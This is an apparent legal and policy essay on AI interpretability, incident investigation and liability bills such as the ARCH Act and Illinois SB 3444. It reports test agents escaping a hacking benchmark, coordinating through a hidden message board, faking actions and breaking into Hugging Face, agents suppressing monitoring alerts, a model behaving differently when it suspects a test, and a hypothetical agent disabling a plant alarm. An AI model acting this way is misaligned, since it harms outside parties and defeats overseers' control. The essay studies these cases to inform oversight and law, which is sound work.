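Interpretability has already changed what a developer reported about a model before releasing it. Henry describes a test from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80 it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and steering away from some of these directions led it to take the harmful action in as many as 8 or 9% of cases. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

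An inspector who could only query the model would have recorded a perfect score. Even the worst result was a little better than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The finding gave a more realistic estimate of the model's behaviour, but Anthropic released the model anyway. Public cases in which interpretability evidence stopped a release are hard to find. Such evidence may count indirectly, through the broad assessments that developers rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, uses such an assessment to argue that its models are unlikely to have severe, hidden and unintended aims.

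Investigators of the serious incidents of 2026 relied mainly on text. Järviniemi and colleagues used reruns and the model's own statements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcripts of the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. To find other cases in which its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, a scale at which no one could examine a model's activations by hand.

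Henry also searched the two main reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Neither mentions interpretability. METR could not even query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. Interpretability is missing partly because the tools are immature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most of them struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, which fairly describes the systems that caused these incidents.

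Lawmakers could address the lack of access more easily than the immature tools. After the *Benavides* crash, the police kept the car's computer for years, and it proved decisive. A rule could similarly require a developer to preserve the exact model involved in a serious incident, along with its logs, even if nobody can yet interpret everything in it.

### Whether a court could rely on the results

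American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Among other things, they consider whether the expert's method can be tested and how often it gives the wrong answer. Nobody knows the error rate of any interpretability method for detecting deception in frontier models. Taylor, Black and colleagues state that they cannot estimate one from their game, which involved ten models, counting the practice round, and one team of auditors. AuditBench has more data, but it allowed the auditor ten guesses about what a model was hiding, and a prosecutor who offered ten theories would be unlikely to persuade a jury. All these tests used faults that researchers had planted, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident.

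Even a fairly accurate test could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90% of models with hidden dangerous abilities and wrongly flags 10% of those without them. If regulators test 100 models and five have such abilities, they should expect about four or five correct alarms and nine or ten false ones. The chance that a flagged model has them would be only about one in three, which is too low to win an ordinary civil claim but enough to justify a closer look. In the bottled-water example, the auditor used interpretability to decide what to test and then relied on the model's behaviour for proof. Courts and regulators should probably do the same for now.

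Audits are hard to repeat. Human auditors vary in skill and can't redo an exercise once they know the answer. AI auditors can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and auditor for others to use, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's data for testing whether visible reasoning reveals misbehaviour. But outsiders can't repeat white-box tests of a closed model without the developer's permission. Open weights only partly solve this problem, because examining a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a great deal of computing power.

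If the law required an audit, developers could train models to pass it, and the training might remove only the signs of a fault. AuditBench gives some idea of how much training can affect an audit. Averaged across its tools, the auditor found the hidden behaviour 51% of the time in the versions that were easiest to audit and 22% of the time in the hardest. The versions had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. White-box tests are also vulnerable. Henry cites research by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe stopped detecting anything, although this required either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and developers always have the latter.

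In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse audits of AI agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. They conclude that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden. Occasional audits can still deter every type of agent in their model, as long as the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance when an audit will happen. Regulators could apply the same idea to developers by keeping some probes and test questions secret, changing them often and requiring logs that neither the model nor the company can edit.

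### Asking more of machines than of people

These methods are unreliable, but people have no comparable way to inspect a human mind. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes this argument about government agencies, whose expert decisions judges often cannot assess. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have therefore focused more on whether an agency kept a record and gave reasons than on whether it was right. Caputo suggests that advances in interpretability and related fields may eventually let overseers verify the substance of an AI system's decisions in ways impossible with human officials, but treats this as more speculative than the rest of the article.

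If Caputo is right, the law should require more of AI than Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, since they wanted explanations from AI only where the law would require them from a human. Some of the extra requirements are already practical. A developer that has kept the model and the data can rerun a loan decision 1,000 times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human loan officer. Requiring a developer to prove from a model's activations that the model had no bad intentions would be premature, because on present evidence neither the developer nor the court could tell whether the proof was sound.

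For the near future, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of each AI system they use. Courts would defer to agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. If an update changed a system enough, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Frontier laws could include a similar rule, because an audit covers only the version examined, and the developer may replace that version before the auditors finish interpreting it.

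## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Outside researchers investigated within weeks, and California sued within four months, so this is one of the few cases in which people have pursued both insight into how an AI system worked and liability for what it did.

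### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves it got in. According to OpenAI's report, the company left off the safeguards it builds into its products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

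METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The ExploitGym team estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 some of them found that they could leave messages for each other in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

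Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have received perfect scores without attacking anyone. Instead they spent days trying to fool the imagined check, and went to Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

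METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had concluded the agents were after the answers to the test. Locking away the answers would not have stopped an agent that wanted to know how OpenAI would score it, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

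The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other outside service. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and tighten its defences. The harm was fairly mild for an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, but OpenAI did little to limit it, because it noticed nothing until six days after the attack had ended.

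### The access OpenAI gave METR

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The company gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full visible reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

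OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. Just before, METR had published its view of what such an investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that this included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether a developer's remedies would address the causes. METR could therefore establish what the agents did and, with less confidence, why. It could not determine whether OpenAI had been careless, which a court hearing a negligence claim would most want to know.

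OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty exact quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR admits in a footnote that its investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about whether developers would invite them again.

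The evidence was weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. The transcripts often ran to millions of word fragments, too many for three people to read. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to it.

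The agents had also faked actions in at least 96 transcripts, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. They showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scoring program would not read it. The visible reasoning was therefore probably a better record in this case than the log of actions, though newer models may write down less of their reasoning. METR never found out why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12.

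### Whether reading the records earlier would have helped

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and its report describes them frankly.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders responsible for incidents still did not grasp the board's significance in July |
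| June 27 | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the service that supplied their software | Shut the service down, fixed the flaw and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Suspicious activity on its own systems | Contacted Hugging Face the next day |

By July 5 OpenAI knew enough to stop. It repaired one hole, but within about a day of the restart the agents had found another way to communicate. The records showed that agents stuck on a task would work together to get around whatever contained them, which was more important than the location of the hole. In a June 26 transcript that METR read, an agent discovers others using a message board to help one another. Someone who understood that transcript and had the authority to cancel the restart would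 probably have prevented the attack.

After the restart, there was still time to detect the problem. Suppose 30,000 agents were running (METR says only that there were tens of thousands) and 530 of them had found the message board before the attack began. A random sample of 100 transcripts would then have had about a five in six chance of including at least one from those 530 agents. An automatic monitor could have read many more transcripts. OpenAI was not using its product safeguards on these tests, but says they would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

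The frontier laws might not have helped. If the July 5 discovery had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit would have let OpenAI report it as late as July 20, a week after the attack was over. If New York's 72-hour limit had been in force and applied, OpenAI would have had to report by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Even then, an official would have had to read the report at once and persuade OpenAI to stop. A rule requiring developers to suspend a test whenever agents break out of it would have been simpler and, in this case, more useful than an audit every six months.

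### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the traditional examples are a blocked road or a polluted river. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

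The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing while assuring the public that it kept strict control, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses the company of breaking its own policies, including its safety framework's call for continuous monitoring (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

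Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI. California's Assembly Bill 316 still lets OpenAI dispute foreseeability, but the warnings of June 27 and July 5 make that difficult.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face, which had already disclosed a break-in on July 16. Discovery should settle this, since the messages between the companies are dated.

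Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Courts can count violations more broadly, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, that counted each misleading communication separately. Even so, the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. None of this money would compensate Hugging Face for its costs.

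OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI makes a better argument in its report, that nobody can measure what a model can do if safeguards stop it from trying. Frontier laws depend on developers running tests without such safeguards. A rule that punished every failed test could lead developers to run fewer, but Bonta's complaint is mostly about how OpenAI contained and monitored its tests.

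### An accident without a product

Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not supplied the research model to anyone. It did sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies that joined the attack were running in OpenAI's own test without the usual safeguards. Hugging Face's complaint would be about how OpenAI ran that test. Similarly, if a prototype car left its maker's test track and hit a neighbour's wall, the neighbour could complain about how the company ran the track, whether or not the car ever went on sale.

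*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says that the model was an internal prototype. The difference matters because, if the model had been on the market, a court would at least have to consider a claim that its design was defective.

Negligence does apply to tests. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would not have restarted them on July 7, though it might struggle to recover costs that a court considered purely economic. Vicarious liability would raise the question of whether the attack fell within the scope of the agents' job, because OpenAI had told them to hack something other than Hugging Face. Weil's proposal to treat frontier development like blasting would fit the facts better, because strict liability for blasting applies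 to an activity and does not require a product.

Liability could have changed the decision to restart. Suppose a two-week pause would have cost OpenAI $2 million and cut the chance of a $20 million break-in from 30% to 5%. The pause would have reduced outsiders' expected losses by $5 million, but OpenAI would have had a financial reason to choose it only if it expected to pay at least 40% of any losses. But Hugging Face might not sue. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident, it presented the two companies as partners in responding to it, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

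Federal hacking law has a different gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers and lets some victims sue, but its main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, and Representative Trahan has drafted another measure, the CLAIM Act.

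Any law of this kind has to replace the hacker's intention with something else. If a developer had to pay whenever its agents broke in somewhere, Hugging Face would only have to prove whose agents they were. A recklessness standard would focus on what OpenAI's staff knew on July 5. Recklessness is a reasonable basis for criminal punishment, but applying it to individual employees could backfire. The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 left a record of their decision, and engineers who feared prosecution might avoid leaving such records.

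### Records that serve both sides

Records that help investigators prevent future accidents can also help a plaintiff win a lawsuit over a past one. California's complaint repeats figures that METR had published less than three months earlier. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that saw this happen might investigate less, or at least publish less.

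OpenAI may already have become more cautious about what it shares. It gave three invited researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the researchers learned far more than the state did, even though they had no legal powers and the state could go to court.

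The threat of a lawsuit can also lead a company to preserve evidence. Park reports that fifteen Republican attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the incident. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so a future investigator may still be able to test it.

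Aviation has dealt with this conflict for decades. US law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages. In practice, the ban covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports. Board employees can testify about what they observed but not about their opinions. A judge may let the parties obtain a cockpit recording only after deciding that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and must then keep the recording confidential.

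Under a similar rule for AI, METR's conclusions about the agents' motives would stay out of court, but Hugging Face could still demand the transcripts and the records of what OpenAI's staff decided on June 27. A judge could treat the agents' visible reasoning like a cockpit recording and protect it from wider publication, which would address some of OpenAI's concerns about trade secrets. The rule would protect OpenAI less than it might hope, since the underlying records are the most damaging evidence. Extending the protection to those records would be a mistake, because the plaintiffs in *Benavides* would have had a much weaker case without the collision snapshot.

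The rule works in aviation partly because the board can demand evidence and decides for itself what to investigate. It usually lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to the inquiry, but not lawyers or insurers. If lawmakers copied only the ban on using reports in court, AI developers would gain protection and could still decide what investigators saw. METR's call for independent investigations would be a better starting point if the law gave investigators a right of access and, in return, kept their conclusions out of damages suits.

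Airlines also have less to fear from an investigation because they often have to pay anyway. On most international flights, an airline is liable for up to a little over $200,000 in proven losses for each passenger killed or injured, even if no one shows that it was careless. If developers were similarly liable for break-ins by agents they were testing, Hugging Face could recover its costs based on facts OpenAI has already admitted. OpenAI would then have less reason to keep METR away from questions about its safeguards, though the answers could still help a state bring a case like California's.

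## Two opposite bills on catastrophic harm

Two bills from 2026 deal with accidents far worse than the break-in at Hugging Face. Both apply from about 100 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, but they treat developers' liability in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, in July as a model bill for states. It would make the developer of a frontier model pay for such a disaster however careful it had been. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, in February. Under his bill, a developer that had published two documents would pay nothing unless it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

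California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which focused on disclosure. LawAI, a research institute, quotes him as calling SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill".

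Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed giving developers immunity in exchange for documentation. Her federal RISE Act was the first stand-alone bill of its kind, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). It would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor, made a mistake using their AI, provided the developers had published details of the model's training, testing and instructions. Congress has not passed it. Under the act, a patient could still sue the doctor, who probably has insurance, but after a catastrophe the developer may be the only one able to pay.

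### The clauses compared

| | ARCH Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries | 100 people killed or seriously injured |
| Other harm | Over $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | At least $1 billion in property damage |
| Cause | Any, including many small accidents within 12 months | A weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a human |
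| Developers covered | Those that have trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and control a model capable of catastrophe | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing |
| Standard | Strict liability | Liability only for intent or recklessness, if the developer has published its documents |
| Open weights | Liability for foreseeable catastrophes for five years | No special rule |
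| Contracts | Customers' promises to cover the developer are void | No rule |

The definitions overlap less than they appear to from the numbers. The ARCH Act adds up accidents over a year, so it might cover 100 suicides that courts traced to one company's chatbots, or 100 deaths from a model's bad medical advice, even if the same model had saved thousands of patients. SB 3444's definition closely follows one in the first version of New York's RAISE Act. New York's legislators used it to define harms that developers would have to guard against, but Cunningham used it to exempt careless developers from paying for such harms.

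SB 3444 would therefore treat a developer better after a bigger accident. Victims of its carelessness could sue for negligence over $900 million in damage but might get nothing if the damage came to $1.1 billion. Except where weapons are involved, the shield also applies only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", so a developer would want to prove that nobody was supervising its agent. California's Assembly Bill 316, by contrast, bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

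The ARCH Act bars that defence too, along with the argument that a model behaved unexpectedly. Developers could still dispute causation. The main example of a catastrophe in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is someone making a bioweapon with a model's help. That may be the hardest case for plaintiffs to win, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as the only legal cause of the resulting harm, and the act does not specify whether they should do so here.

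If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the ARCH Act would let victims collect full damages from any one of them. It would exempt independent deployers, cloud providers and ordinary users, though people could still sue them under other laws. A developer's parent company would be liable only if it had day-to-day authority over the AI work. A parent could avoid liability by leaving that authority to its subsidiary's managers, much as parent companies can with polluting factories since *Bestfoods*.

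The clause on open weights is milder than the general rule. A company that publishes a model's weights would be liable only for catastrophes it could reasonably foresee within five years, whereas the general rule has neither limit. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the act never defines. SB 3444 would let a developer keep its immunity after publishing weights. The developer would also have less to document, since it must describe how it will monitor a model only if it deploys the model itself.

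Developers often require customers, by contract, to cover claims against the developer. LawAI has recommended that Congress limit such terms, and the ARCH Act would cancel them. But the act covers any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer. Liability insurance is such a contract, so the act, read literally, would cancel the developer's insurance too. This is surely a drafting mistake, and an exception for insurers would fix it.

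To qualify for immunity in Illinois, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it until it released the model. At release, it would also have to publish a transparency report summarising its test results. It could skip both if it expected the new model not to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also qualify if it accepted the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or if it made an agreement letting a federal agency study its models and publish findings about those already released. Complying with another state's similar law would also be enough.

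### A chlorine leak under both bills

In an invented example, an AI agent runs an Illinois city's water plant. When an alarm keeps interrupting its maintenance work, the agent switches the alarm off and opens a valve, and chlorine gas drifts into the streets. The gas kills 120 people, badly injures 600, and causes $1.2 billion in losses. The developer of the underlying model is worth $5 billion. The small company that built the agent is worth $20 million and has promised to cover any claims against the developer.

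Before the model's release, the developer's testers had seen it switch off alarms in 3 of 200 simulated plants. Two engineers asked for a two-month delay. Their managers released the model on schedule, added a warning to the manual and reported publicly that it "occasionally bypassed safeguards in industrial simulations".

Under SB 3444, the leak qualifies as a critical harm, because no human approved the agent's actions and a person who did the same could face a manslaughter charge. The families would argue that the developer was reckless, since it knew what the model might do. The developer would reply that it was careless at worst, since it had disclosed the problem and warned its customers. The bill doesn't specify who has to prove recklessness, but the families would want the engineers' messages either way. If the jury found only carelessness, the developer would owe the families nothing.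 The families could sue the small company, but its $20 million is less than 2% of their losses, and the developer might claim its own legal costs from that money.

Under the ARCH Act, the families would have to show that the model caused the leak, but the engineers' messages would hardly matter. The developer would owe the full $1.2 billion and could pay it. The families would still need the agent's log, which the act does not require anyone to keep. They would also have little reason to investigate the small company or the city, even if a cheap lock on the valve would have prevented the leak.

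### What became of them

OpenAI supported SB 3444 at first. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of state rules, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). Weil told Munis the bill was "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior said victims would find intent very hard to prove. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

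Cunningham said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. In May, OpenAI disowned the liability shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer said the company had supported the bill for its approach to safety, and that some people took its silence about the shield as an endorsement. This is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statements, since the shield was the bill's central provision. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

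Illinois instead passed Senate Bill 315, a frontier AI law that requires outside audits. Both companies supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The yearly audits check only whether companies meet their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that audits start in 2028. The law does not change liability rules. Victims cannot sue under it, but Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* notes that they can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

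No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act. If even one state adopted it, the whole industry could be affected, because the act would apply to any model that people in the state can use, even if the harm happened elsewhere. Courts might not let a single state apply its law that broadly. In Congress, Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

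Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes special liability rules for AI altogether. He argues that general legal principles are enough and that heavier penalties for AI would favour rich companies over start-ups. His objection about start-ups is weaker against the ARCH Act, which exempts nearly all of them, than against laws that cover everyone who uses AI. His case for relying on general principles also counts against SB 3444, since immunity for AI developers is a special rule too.

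### When nobody can pay

The ARCH Act would make less difference in a disaster that cost $200 billion. The $5 billion developer could pay at most 2.5% of that, so it would still spend too little on safety beforehand. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that no insurer could absorb such a loss, but its bill contains no remedy for this.

If a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, Weil would let courts award punitive damages based on the larger risk, even without malice or recklessness. Suppose one flaw gives this developer's model a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing the $200 billion catastrophe. The developer could not pay for $195 billion of the catastrophe, which leaves $195 million in expected harm uncovered. If a court would add $1.95 billion to the damages for the small accident, the 10% chance of paying that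 would raise the developer's expected costs by the same $195 million. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw before either accident happened.

The Hugging Face attack is the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but showed that hundreds of agents could escape a test and work together. A court would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows. The developer's own tests would be some of the best evidence, so the developer might run fewer of them. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. This award would be 195 times the compensation, although courts may also consider the harm that could have happened. Weil's method also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe.

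Compulsory insurance wouldn't depend on a lucky warning. In Ramakrishnan's example, raising safety spending from $50 million to $200 million cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. An insurer with $50 billion at stake would expect to pay $200 million less in claims, so it could offer the developer a discount larger than the extra $150 million in safety spending. The insurer would have to inspect developers to know which ones deserved the discount, and it could refuse to cover any that didn't allow an inspection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Politico that compulsory insurance would be "a decent step" because it would push insurers to work out what the risks are.

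His own institute, LawAI, has published a more pessimistic post on insurance. It argues that insurers probably cannot model the worst AI risks or persuade developers to reduce them, so stricter liability would do little to make many kinds of AI safer. This is a serious objection to relying on insurers, but it applies less to the richest developers, which would have plenty of their own money at stake.

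Insurers' behaviour so far supports the pessimists. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers consider the risks too broad, varied and obscure to price. These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, and the claims are fairly ordinary, such as a solar company's $110 million lawsuit against Google over false search results. Insurers that hesitate to cover false search results are unlikely to sell $50 billion of cover against a pandemic, and a law that required such cover would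 in effect ban frontier models.

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, up to a total of around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress would decide what to do for the remaining victims. In serious accidents, operators give up most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. PPC Land reports that insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

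Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, and if five of them each promised up to $10 billion, victims could collect up to $50 billion. But Weil points out that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents and have no such agreement about AI. He told Politico that limiting developers' liability without nuclear-style regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Federal inspectors also work at every American nuclear plant, which is far more access than any frontier AI law gives.

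### What immunity would buy

There is a reasonable case for giving developers some protection. A company that fears lawsuits may avoid looking for dangers, and victims of a $200 billion catastrophe would recover little from a $5 billion company anyway. But SB 3444's immunity would start at $1 billion in damage, and the largest developers could pay for disasters many times that size. The bill would therefore shield them from ordinary negligence claims over accidents they can afford, where the threat of a lawsuit is most likely to affect what they do.

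Illinois would have received very little in return. The safety protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests and protects its models, and an illustration of what the developer "may" do if a model seems dangerous. The developer could redact trade secrets, and no one would check the redactions or the rest of the document. Readers of the report in the chlorine example would have learned that the model occasionally bypassed safeguards, but not that it did so in 3 of 200 tests or that two engineers had wanted to wait.

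California's SB 53 had already made most of this information public, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the European code. They had also agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models. Any of these might have qualified them for the shield, so the bill would have rewarded the companies mainly for what they were already doing.

If immunity led the firm in Ramakrishnan's example to cut its safety spending from $50 million to $10 million, the expected harm to everyone else would rise by $1 billion. Publishing a report could offset that increase only if someone used it to prevent accidents, and SB 3444 gave no official the power to delay a release.

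A better bargain would require access that developers do not already give. The federal agreement in SB 3444 comes closest, because it would let officials test the models themselves, but developers could choose an easier option. A legislature could make testing a condition of protection, let the testers retrain the model, and require the developer to preserve the model and its logs after an accident. The protection should also end if the developer misleads the testers or stops following its protocol after release. SB 3444 would require developers to follow the protocol only until release, and it forbids false statements about a federal agreement but sets no penalty for them.

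The legislature should also offer developers a weaker protection than immunity. It could bar punitive damages against a developer that had passed outside tests, or it could follow the nuclear model and cap the developer's liability in exchange for requiring it to pay without proof of fault. If the cap were $2 billion and the developer had enough insurance or assets to cover it, the families in the chlorine example would receive their full $1.2 billion. The developer would know the most it could lose, and it would have less reason to hide the engineers' messages because the families would not need them to win.
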